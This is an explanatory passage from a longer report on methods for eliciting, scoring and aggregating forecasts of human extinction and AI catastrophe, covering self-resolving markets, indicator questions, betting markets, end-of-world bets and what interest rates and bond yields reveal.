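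The proof requires many respondents who reason by Bayes' rule from the same starting beliefs, and those who hold the same opinion must draw the same conclusion from it about everyone else's. Respondents must also be unsure how opinion is divided. If they already know from a published survey that 30% will say yes, and they all predict 30%, both answers score ln(1) = 0 and respondents have no incentive to be honest. The XPT's participants were probably close to that position after months of reading each other's forecasts.

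Even when the truth serum works, it only gets people to say what they think. A group that believed in astrology would earn good scores for reporting forecasts based on horoscopes. In Prelec's basic version, people choose between categories, so a researcher who wants to separate 0.1% from 0.01% would need narrow categories and enough respondents in each.

### A market that settles itself

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which traders arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and replace the current one with their own. After each trade, the market has a fixed chance of closing, such as 2%. When it closes, the final trader's forecast takes the place of the outcome.

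Suppose a trader changes the forecast from p to q, and the final forecast turns out to be r. Her payment is proportional to

r ln(q / p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

If a forecaster lowers the forecast from 10% to 5% and the market ends at 4%, the formula gives 0.024, so she earns $2.42 at $100 a point. If she had raised it to 20% instead, she would have lost $8.53.

The final trader knows the most, because she has seen everyone else's forecast. But the traders just before her could try to mislead her. One of them could post 20%, hoping she would take it as evidence and end up near 20% too. The last few traders therefore get a flat fee, whatever they forecast. Earlier traders have less influence on the final forecast, because others will add their own information in between. No trader knows when she trades whether she will be among the last. With a 2% chance of closing after each trade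 and a flat fee for the last ten traders, a trader has an 18% chance of getting the fee and an 82% chance of being scored.

This design handles lazy agreement better than reciprocal scoring does. If Anna, Bob and Charlie all repeat the same number, none of them improves the forecast, so they all earn zero.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a trader does best by being honest if she expects the others to be honest. They assume a large enough pool of informed traders who are perfectly rational, care only about their expected payment, start from the same beliefs and know all this about each other. They also assume that each trader's forecast reveals what she knows, and that traders' pieces of information are independent conditional on the true answer.

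The assumption that traders have independent evidence is hard to satisfy for extinction. Suppose ten traders start at 1% and have all read the same essay, which should double the odds of extinction. Because they share one piece of evidence, the forecast should rise to 2%. If each of them mistakes the earlier trades for new evidence and doubles the odds again, the market forecast reaches 91%.

The assumption that participants start from the same beliefs is even harder to defend. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot disagree once their final probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. The XPT's participants saw each other's forecasts and kept disagreeing, which suggests that they don't meet the theorem's conditions. Suppose that half the traders in a market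 believe the probability is 20%, half believe it is 0.12%, and neither camp learns from the other. A trader who doesn't know which camp the last trader will be from maximises her expected payment by posting the average, about 10%, although neither camp believes it.

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market designed to avoid relying on the last trader's opinion. Traders can submit pieces of evidence as well as forecasts, and after a set number of pieces the market picks an outcome at random, favouring the one with the most evidence behind it. The main example is comparing language models on a task, where a piece of evidence is a test question that each model gets right or wrong. Arguments about extinction don't come in equal units like that, and the random draw is also a problem at low probabilities. If the setting that controls the randomness is 0.2, the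 market will settle on extinction 0.67% of the time even when every piece of evidence points to survival, which is higher than most of the superforecasters' medians for individual causes of extinction.

### The XPT's better predictors of opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe. This does not prove that the lower forecasts are more accurate.

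The pattern could arise without any difference in skill. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, and most forecasts of extinction are near zero while a few are very high. Suppose the group's median is 1% and each forecaster guesses it by starting from their own forecast and moving halfway towards the true median. Someone who believes 0.1% would guess 0.55% and be off by less than half a percentage point, while someone who believes 21% would guess 11% and be off by ten points. The more worried forecaster would look much worse at predicting other people's views, even though both made the same mistake.

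The finding also depends on who took part. In a tournament with a median forecast of 20%, the same test could make the sceptics look like the poor judges of opinion. The most worried participants overestimated everyone else's worry about AI, perhaps because they had listened less carefully to the other side. That would count against their judgement, but it falls far short of evidence about whether humanity will survive.

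### Updating on an early indicator

Earlier events have the advantage that the world settles them. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe (X) a 5% chance, and picks an indicator (I) that should show up in the next few years. She thinks the indicator has an 80% chance of occurring if the catastrophe is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't. Her overall probability for the indicator is

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 42%

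If it occurs, Bayes' rule gives

P(X | I) = (0.05 × 0.8) / 0.42 ≈ 9.5%

and if it doesn't,

P(X | not I) = (0.05 × 0.2) / 0.58 ≈ 1.7%

The average of these two answers, weighted by 42% and 58%, equals the current forecast of 5%, as it must. A form can use this as a check. Someone who says 5% now, 10% if the indicator occurs and 5% if it doesn't has made a mistake somewhere, because she expects her forecast to go up on average and should have raised it already.

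The check can't confirm the 80% and 40% figures, which are also judgements. A forecaster who gives the indicator an 80% chance either way will learn nothing from it. Recording both figures beforehand helps, because people can easily decide after the event that they had expected it all along.

An indicator can also help predict an outcome without causing it. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates. A forecaster who thinks masks save lives may still expect more deaths if a government requires them, because governments are more likely to do so in a bad outbreak. Similarly, news that a company had to shut down a power-seeking AI system could raise someone's estimate of extinction risk, but that would not mean the shutdown was a bad idea.

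### Finding indicators worth watching

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find informative indicators systematically. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of occurring and would change that probability a lot. Usually they traced a path of events through three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with exact criteria.

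Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecasts of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. From these answers, the researchers calculated what share of a person's uncertainty about extinction each question could be expected to remove. For the invented indicator above, the share is about 8% if uncertainty means entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. The best real questions did no better:

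| Question | Expected share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| By 2050, AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems take away rights or freedoms from a sizeable part of a country's population | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning passes a set level | 1.68% |
| By 2050, developers have to disable a power-seeking AI at a cost of over $5 million | 1.59% |
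| Best of the ten popular questions from forecasting websites | 0.28% |

The criteria were exact. For example, the 2030 question about lost rights resolves to yes if AI systems freeze assets affecting at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or if they keep at least 5% of people of voting age from taking part in a national election.

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The interviews' advantage is not surprising, because they were designed to produce informative questions, whereas questions on the websites aren't chosen for that purpose.

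The figures come from eight people, who gave some of their answers in a minute or less. The figures also measure how much the forecasters *expect* to change their minds, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking after 2030 whether the forecasters actually do. The most informative question also has a practical drawback, since by the time AI has caused large-scale deaths, it may be late to start preparing.

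The interviewed experts and the superforecasters seemed to want different evidence. Superforecasters cared most about concrete harm, while experts gave more weight to advanced capabilities and to whether developers had managed to align their systems. The groups were small, and nearly all the experts were more worried than the superforecasters, so the difference could come from their training or from the views they already held. Either way, organisers who use only one side's indicators risk choosing events that the other side will dismiss.

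### When both sides expect the same decade

An indicator can help show who was right only if the two sides give it different probabilities. If worried forecasters give an event a 60% chance and sceptics give it 30%, its occurrence favours the worried side by 2 to 1. If both sides say 40%, the outcome favours neither, even if it changes everyone's forecast.

Karger and colleagues found that the participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) who were most concerned about AI risk differed from the others only in their long-range forecasts. Most near-term results will therefore do little to settle the disagreement about AI risk.

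Experts and superforecasters expected different things from AI in the short run. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, it found that AI had done better than either group expected on four tests. The table gives the probability that the institute reports each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
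| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. They clearly aren't, since faster progress in language models probably explains all of them. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. This supports the experts' view of how fast AI was improving, but they could be right about that and still be wrong about whether AI will kill everyone.

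Experts were further off than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the machines captured 10,000. Both groups overestimated progress in heavy industry, although they had underestimated it in software.

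### Whether short-run skill carries over to extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that it was more accurate than extending the trend.

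On these questions, the superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts, which weakens a common argument for trusting their 1% over the experts' 6%, that they are better forecasters in general. The result doesn't support the experts' figure either, because forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

The missing correlation is hard to interpret. Skill at short-run questions may have nothing to do with judging extinction, but the test was also weak. It used 38 questions, many about rare events or slow changes, and nearly all of the participants were capable forecasters. A study of professional basketball players might find little connection between height and points scored for a similar reason, because all the players are tall. The institute's sample of educated members of the public adds a wider range of skill. They were 1.82 standard deviations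 less accurate than the typical participant, yet their median probability of extinction, when given as a percentage, fell between those of the two more accurate groups.

Evidence from longer horizons is scarce because someone has to make the forecasts and then wait. In 2023, Philip Tetlock and three colleagues published an analysis of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Both change slowly, so forecasters had a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy declined faster on borders as the horizon lengthened.

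That is some reason to think skill can last for decades when people understand what drives a slow process. It also counts against assuming that generalists always do better, as they often have in shorter tournaments. But by 1988 several countries had built nuclear weapons and others had tried, so specialists in proliferation knew what the steps looked like. Forecasters of extinction have no earlier case to study, and the XPT's horizon of 78 years is three times as long as the longest in Tetlock's data.

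A good short-run record is still evidence of useful habits, such as checking how often similar events have happened and revising forecasts by sensible amounts. Those habits should help with the parts of an extinction forecast that resemble ordinary questions, such as how fast AI will improve or whether a treaty will last. They help less with the final step, estimating whether a powerful technology would kill everyone, where worried and sceptical forecasters disagree most.

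More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts put the chance at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no, which both groups think likelier, would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 and so would do little to settle the disagreement.

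## What betting markets and interest rates can reveal

A worried AI researcher and a sceptical superforecaster can disagree for months without either losing money. In a betting market, anyone who thinks the price is wrong can try to profit by trading against it. Interest rates might work similarly on a much larger scale, because people who lend money for thirty years have to consider what the world will be like by then.

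### How trades become a price

In January 2026, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported, several thousand people had put $6 million into a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power by the end of the month. The price implied a 20% chance.

A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, while a "no" contract does the reverse. When "yes" costs 20 cents, a trader who believes the chance is 30% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract. A trader who believes it is 10% can buy "no" for 80 cents and expects to get back 90. Buying "yes" raises its price and buying "no" lowers it, until nobody wants to trade at the current price.

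The final price depends on who has money as well as on what people believe. If every trader bets to maximize the long-run growth of her savings, the price is the average belief weighted by wealth. If people who believe the probability is 10% have $900 and people who believe it is 60% have $100, the price is 15 cents. On ordinary questions, people who are often wrong lose money, so their influence shrinks over time, but that can't happen with extinction.

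### Why an extinction contract can be too low or too high

Suppose a contract pays $1 if humanity dies out within ten years. Nobody would be alive to spend the dollar, so the contract is worth nothing even to a trader who thinks extinction is 50% likely. This problem, which also affects the rewards discussed earlier, pushes the price towards zero.

But somebody has to do the trading that brings the price down. If "yes" costs 2 cents, a trader who is certain that humanity will survive can buy "no" for 98 cents and collect $1 in ten years. Her yearly return is

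(1 / 0.98)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.2%

If a government bond paid 4% a year, the same 98 cents would grow to $1.45. She shouldn't pay more than about 68 cents for "no", since 68 cents in the bond would also become $1. "Yes" could therefore cost as much as 32 cents before she had a financial reason to bet against it.

People may still buy "yes" to make a point, or in the hope of selling it for more after frightening news. Their purchases can hold the price up for years. A platform could solve the lock-up problem by paying interest on staked money, but sceptics would then push the price to zero, whatever anyone believed about extinction.

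As with other rewards, the distortion is much smaller for disasters that most people would survive. A contract on nuclear war that pays in dollars could still trade at a lower price if a war would make dollars less useful.

### Extinction questions on Manifold and Metaculus

On Manifold, a website where people bet mostly with play money, one question asks whether humanity will be extinct by 1 January 2030. In a comment that seems to date from 2023, a trader defended a probability of 14% as high but not absurd. The trader multiplied five Metaculus forecasts, from the arrival of advanced AI to the death of the last survivors, and got 3.6%, but thought the true figure would be higher because the steps were linked. Metaculus' direct forecast was only 1.4%, even though it covered extinction from any cause and ran seventy years longer, to 2100.

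The same trader noticed that the price for extinction from any cause was lower than Manifold's price for AI wiping out humanity. If the deadlines match, no coherent forecaster could hold both probabilities. On an ordinary topic, someone could profit from the mismatch, but here the profit would be tiny and years away, or would come after everyone had died.

Questions with almost identical wording can also have quite different prices. At one point, the list of related questions beside Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* showed a 7% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, and a 12% chance of nearly the same event in a version that resolves to N/A in 2027. When a question resolves to N/A, the site cancels the bets and returns the stakes. Traders in that version get their money back sooner but can't earn anything by being right about survival, so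 they have no reason to correct a price of 12%. A five-point gap in play money is weak evidence of what people believe.

A contract's definition of extinction can make it pay out in unexpected circumstances. Manifold's 2030 question counts only biological humans, so it would resolve to yes if everyone had copied their minds onto computers and given up their bodies. This is one of the few cases in which buyers of "yes" could collect their winnings, and some of them might not consider it a catastrophe.

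Some question writers exclude extinction from the contract. Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* is a market on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI pessimist, would then admit that he had been wrong. It resolves to N/A if every human dies within 24 months of the economy becoming mostly automated. That is a sensible way to write a contract, but the resulting price assumes that some people survive.

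Metaculus users don't stake money, so having money tied up can't explain errors in their forecasts. They have only the opposite problem, which is that anyone who correctly predicts extinction won't be alive to benefit from the points. This may partly explain why Manifold's figures for 2030 were several times Metaculus' figure for 2100, although the two sites also attract different people.

### Paying the pessimist in advance

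Winning a bet on extinction is worthless if the money arrives after the world ends, so one solution is for the optimist to pay the pessimist first. The pessimist can spend the money in the meantime, and pays back a larger sum if the world doesn't end.

The best-known bet of this kind is between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). If anyone builds an AI and deliberately uses it to end the world in a particular way, Caplan wins under the bet's terms. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's heirs if they inherit more than $200 from him.

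Let p be the probability that the world ends, A the payment now, B the repayment, T the number of years between them and r the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. The pessimist breaks even when the payment equals the expected repayment in today's money:

A = (1 − p) × B / (1 + r)^T

With $100 paid at the start, $200 repaid after 13 years, and no interest, p is 50%. At a real interest rate of 3%, the $200 is worth $136 in 2017, and p falls to about 27%. At 5.5%, p falls to zero, because anyone could double their money in 13 years without betting. Caplan calls the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

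If both men cared only about money and discounted future money at 3% a year, their agreement would show only that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom above 27% and Caplan put it below. The two-to-one odds therefore don't mean that Yudkowsky's probability was 50%. Yudkowsky also wrote that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong belief on his part. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, and he joked that he wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world.

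Caplan also has to trust that Yudkowsky will pay. If he thinks there is a 20% chance that Yudkowsky will default even if the world survives, his break-even probability drops from 27% to 8%. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that the subject of the bet makes default more likely, because a person who expects the world to end has less reason to save. Asking Yudkowsky to deposit $200 as security would protect Caplan, but Yudkowsky could then no longer spend the money, which was the purpose of paying him in advance.

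The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differs from any other loan, since a mortgage also wouldn't have to be repaid after the world ended. The bet mainly puts two people's opinions on record. Financially it is little different from a loan, so a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at less than 5.5% above inflation should do that instead.

Later bets have much shorter terms. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes paying a second pessimist $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. The odds are still two to one, but with less than four years of interest at 3%, the break-even probability is about 44%. Someone who put the risk at 35% should therefore have accepted the 2017 terms but refused the later ones.

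*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet. The optimist paid €10,000 in return for €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027. The €10,000 went to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. This improves on the usual design, since a pessimist may get more from trying to prevent a catastrophe than from a few years of extra spending. The optimist put the yearly risk of extinction at 1 in 10 million, but he would have wanted the bet just as much at 1 in 1,000, so his stake isn't evidence for one figure over the other.

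Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and he thinks they would if they took their view seriously. This is a fair challenge to somebody who is nearly certain of doom by 2030, but it has much less force against somebody who puts the probability at 20%, because by her own estimate she has an 80% chance of having to repay the debt.

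### Refuge tickets and near misses

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested trading tickets to refuges, which are shelters that could keep some people alive through a disaster. A place in a refuge becomes valuable in a disaster, when money stops being useful, so people who think a disaster is likely should pay more for a ticket today. The seller gets the money beforehand, while it can still be spent.

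Suppose a buyer would value a place in a refuge at $500,000 if the disaster came and at nothing otherwise. If she puts the chance of disaster at 1%, the place is worth $5,000 to her. An observer who sees only the price can't tell whether she puts the chance at 1% and values the place at $500,000 in a disaster, or puts it at 0.1% and values the place at $5 million. Changes in the price are easier to interpret. If it doubles in a week while the refuge stays the same, buyers have probably become more worried. Even then, the price reflects only disasters that the refuge would protect people from, not those that would kill everyone inside.

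Stuart Armstrong raises a different objection in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*. He grants that many disasters would take time to kill everyone and that some markets might keep working for a while. But he worries that people are irrational about such risks and that trading would correct only their overestimates. Traders who overestimate the danger gradually lose their money, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens, and then only if the refuges honour the tickets.

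The imbalance is large for rare events. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, someone who sells tickets as though the risk were zero has a 60% chance of going fifty years without a loss. In that case, a buyer who judges the risk perfectly would lose the price of her ticket every year, and anyone comparing their bank balances would think the seller was the better forecaster.

Armstrong proposes markets in near misses instead, such as an asteroid passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war between nuclear powers or an accident in a biological laboratory. These happen repeatedly and leave people alive to trade, so traders can lose money whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk. The prices would help forecasters estimate how often the world comes close to a catastrophe. But forecasters would still have to judge how likely a near miss is to become a catastrophe,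 as they do when they start from historical near misses. The self-resolving markets described earlier also avoid waiting for an outcome, by paying traders for agreeing with a later trader.

Whether anyone can trade on near misses depends partly on the law. According to Astral Codex Ten, American regulators had by January 2026 accepted betting on sports but disapproved of contracts that might seem insensitive, such as those on wars. Kalshi, which operates in the United States, took 81% of its monthly volume from sports. Polymarket's share was 37%, and it had mostly operated offshore, where it could offer many contracts on wars and politics. Polymarket was moving into the United States, and Astral Codex Ten did not know whether it could keep offering those contracts there. Regulators would presumably object more to a contract on the deaths of a tenth of humanity than to one on a border war.

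Even the permitted contracts on war have been hard to settle. After American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president in January 2026, Polymarket ruled that this was not an invasion, because its rules required an attempt to control territory. Another Polymarket contract relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before the deadline, a map briefly and wrongly showed that Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. The market resolved to yes, and the institute later said the change was unapproved. A contract on a death toll would give people a similar reason to tamper with or delay the count.

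Betting platforms now handle billions of dollars a month, but Astral Codex Ten observes that they rarely cover the questions that important disagreements depend on, such as whether AI will be misaligned. Many of those questions take a long time to resolve, and platforms can earn more from sports.

### The argument from interest rates

Bond markets are far larger than betting markets, and some bonds already take decades to mature. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

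A lender gives up something today in return for more later. If she expects to be much richer in twenty years, extra money will matter less to her then, so she will lend only at a high rate. If she expects to be dead, she has no reason to lend at all unless the rate is high enough to compensate for that risk. In the simplest model, economists write this as the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g / σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The term ρ measures how much people prefer the present to the future and includes the yearly chance of extinction. The term σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another.

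With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, close to what rich countries have had. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use to define a successful AI transformation, gives a rate of 31%. If growth stayed at 1% but people expected a 5% chance of extinction every year, the rate would be about 7%. The rate under rapid growth depends heavily on σ, which economists usually put between 0.2 and 2. Over that range, 30% growth gives rates from 151% down to 16%.

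Uncertainty works the other way. People who fear they might end up poor save more, which lowers rates. The fuller version of the rule therefore subtracts a term for the variance of growth:

r = ρ + g / σ − Var / (2σ²)

With σ at 1 and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the last term takes two percentage points off the rate.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to precede higher growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They found a similar relationship in surveys of professional forecasters from 89 countries, and when they looked at changes in growth expectations that came from surges in valuable patents.

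They acknowledge that the long-run comparison shows only a correlation and that its data points overlap. Britain's 36 years of data contain fewer than two separate 20-year periods. None of the countries has grown at anywhere near 30% a year, so the evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size in a transformed economy.

In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, including −2.4% on a 50-year British bond. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

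A third possibility is that other forces determine the level of rates. With the same values of ρ and σ as before, a rate of −2.4% implies that consumption will shrink by 3.4% a year, which would leave British people consuming less than a fifth of what they do now after fifty years. Hardly anyone can have expected that. Chow and colleagues discuss one such force, which is that people save in case they lose their incomes. This saving lowers rates without necessarily changing how rates respond to growth, so changes in rates are more informative than their level.

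### How much risk could hide in a low rate

Low rates are better evidence against near-certainty than against a modest risk. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that humanity will die out within thirty years, and otherwise expect nothing unusual. A 30-year bond is then worth 90% of what it would be worth without the risk, and since

0.9^(−1/30) ≈ 1.0035

its yearly rate rises by only about 0.35 percentage points, for instance from 2% to 2.35%. A 10% chance of enormous wealth has no larger effect, because at worst the bond's payment becomes worthless to an investor in that future too.

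The risks in the XPT affect interest rates even less. The experts' 6% chance of extinction by 2100 adds about 0.08 percentage points to the yearly interest rate, and the superforecasters' 1% adds about 0.01. To tell which group investors agree with, an economist would have to account for everything else that affects interest rates to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

Investors also have little reason to estimate the probability of extinction. A reader commenting on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* wrote that no analyst will get paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% just so a client can decide whether to spend her savings. One rich investor can buy enough of an underpriced share to correct its price, but an investor who expects extinction can't spend enough of her savings to move a whole country's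 interest rate.

An investor who fears a catastrophe could make money if other people came to share her fears while markets were still open. If the real rate on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rose from 2% to 3%, its price would drop by about a quarter, and anyone who had bet against it would profit. But she has to predict when other investors will change their minds as well as what will happen to humanity, and she gains nothing if the danger arrives without warning.

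Other objections concern the link between growth and rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) replies that economic growth is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues themselves discuss a case in which new products keep money valuable no matter how rich people get. For example, if savings could buy thirty more years of healthy life in 2045, even people who expected to be rich would want to save. Rapid growth might not raise rates then, although expected extinction still would.

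Rates may also depend on who gets the benefits. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. But *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) finds that competition for wealth before AI arrives could raise rates well ahead of any breakthrough. Either a rise or a fall in rates is therefore consistent with investors expecting a transformation.

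### Bond yields when companies release AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at changes in bond yields rather than their levels. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. If investors take transformative AI seriously, news about its progress should affect even government bonds, which aren't directly connected with AI.

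They found that long-term yields *fell* around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets by holding the bond to maturity, so the yield falls when the price rises. Some secondhand accounts confuse the two, including MIT Sloan's summary of the research, which says that bond prices fell.

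Many other events move bonds, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the releases with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates from the same years. They got a p-value of 0.039 when they looked at 15 trading days on either side of a release and allowed for the number of bonds they tested. A second test, which shifted the whole history of yields forwards and backwards in time, gave 0.08. With 30 trading days on either side, the p-values were 0.13 and 0.15, so the movements in yields could easily be due to chance.

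They then divided the releases by whether Metaculus' forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved closer (17 releases) or further away (13) around the time of the release. Yields fell mainly around releases in the first group, with a p-value of 0.007 over the shorter period, and did not clearly change around those in the second. That makes the result harder to dismiss as a coincidence, although 17 releases, many of them close together in 2025, is still a small sample.

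The fall in yields is puzzling, because the Ramsey rule predicts that news of faster progress will raise them. Taken literally, the simplest model implies that the average release lowered investors' expectations of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering.

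The second interpretation looks implausible. If each of the 30 releases had lowered the yearly probability by 0.098 percentage points and none of the effect had worn off, the total drop would be 2.9 points. Investors would have to have initially believed that the chance of extinction or boundless wealth was at least 2.9% a year, or almost 60% over thirty years.

Andrews and Farboodi also check whether extinction could be the whole explanation. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked bond that pay out on the same day would both be worthless if humanity were extinct by then. A change in the probability of extinction should therefore move both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio did change at longer maturities, so something else, such as expectations about inflation, must have been moving yields.

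The falling yields have several rival explanations. Good news about AI may shift wealth from people who rely on safe bonds to people who own shares, as in Maresca's model. Or it may enrich people who save much of their income and want safe assets. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, which draws on work with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, also doubts that the falling yields show pessimism about growth. Its explanation is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The price of five-year insurance against an American default barely changed around the releases, which gives that idea little support, though the benefit might come later than five years.

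The type of model seems to matter too. Daniel Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that bond yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. These effects may partly cancel out, so the combined effect on bonds could be small even if each kind of release changes what investors believe. Nobody has settled which explanation is right, so these results are better evidence that investors pay attention to AI than of what they think it will do.

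### Losses that investors have no reason to price

Even a perfectly efficient market would reflect only what matters to the people who trade in it. A bond that matures in 2056 pays in full even if humanity dies out in 2090, so its price need not reflect that risk. Investors may save for their grandchildren, but they can't trade on behalf of the people who would have been born in later centuries, and those people can't trade themselves.

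The gap exists for nearer dangers as well. Someone who would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a car crash might pay about the same to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying with everyone else. Her own chance of dying is the same in both cases, so the amount she would pay doesn't reflect that the second risk is far worse for humanity.

Interest rates can even move in the same direction for the best and worst futures. These are the effects that the Ramsey rule predicts if investors come to expect each one, leaving aside changes in uncertainty:

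| Expected future | Real interest rates | Long-term value |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth that benefits everyone | rise | most of it kept |
| Extinction | rise | lost |
| Permanent tyranny in which investors grow rich | rise | most of it lost |
| Permanent stagnation | fall | most of it lost |

Share prices don't solve this problem. Chow and colleagues note that shares could rise or fall on news of rapid growth, because companies would earn more but investors would discount those earnings at a higher rate. And if a small group of owners prospered under a permanent tyranny, their shares might do very well.

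A contract on a specific outcome, such as one regime controlling every country, could in principle pay out if the regime let the exchange stay open. Its price would still give only the probability of that outcome, and traders who expected to do well under the regime would have no reason to see the outcome as a loss.

Yudkowsky tried to include loss of value in his bet with Caplan. He wrote that he cared most about the vast resources in space that humanity might one day use, and the terms refer to AI diverting most of them to purposes of little human worth. But the terms also require that no biological humans remain on the Earth's surface, so Caplan would win his $200 even if AI took everything else in the universe and left a single village alone.

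## Combining the answers and reading a published figure

Trading combines many opinions into one price, but a survey leaves the researcher with a list of answers to summarise. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The median is 1%, the mean is 11.2%, and the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 0.55%. The mean is about twenty times the figure from the geometric mean of odds.

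### What each summary assumes

To get the geometric mean of odds, the researcher converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the n results together, takes the nth root and converts back:

o = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

p = o / (1 + o)

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. The summaries react very differently when a single forecaster changes her answer:

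| Summary | Original answers | Highest rises from 50% to 90% | Lowest falls from 0.001% to 1 in a quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Mean | 11.2% | 19.2% | 11.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.55% | 0.86% | 0.0056% |

One answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever the other answers are. Some XPT participants answered zero, so an analyst using this statistic would have to drop those answers or replace them with a tiny made-up number. The last column shows how much the choice of that number could matter.

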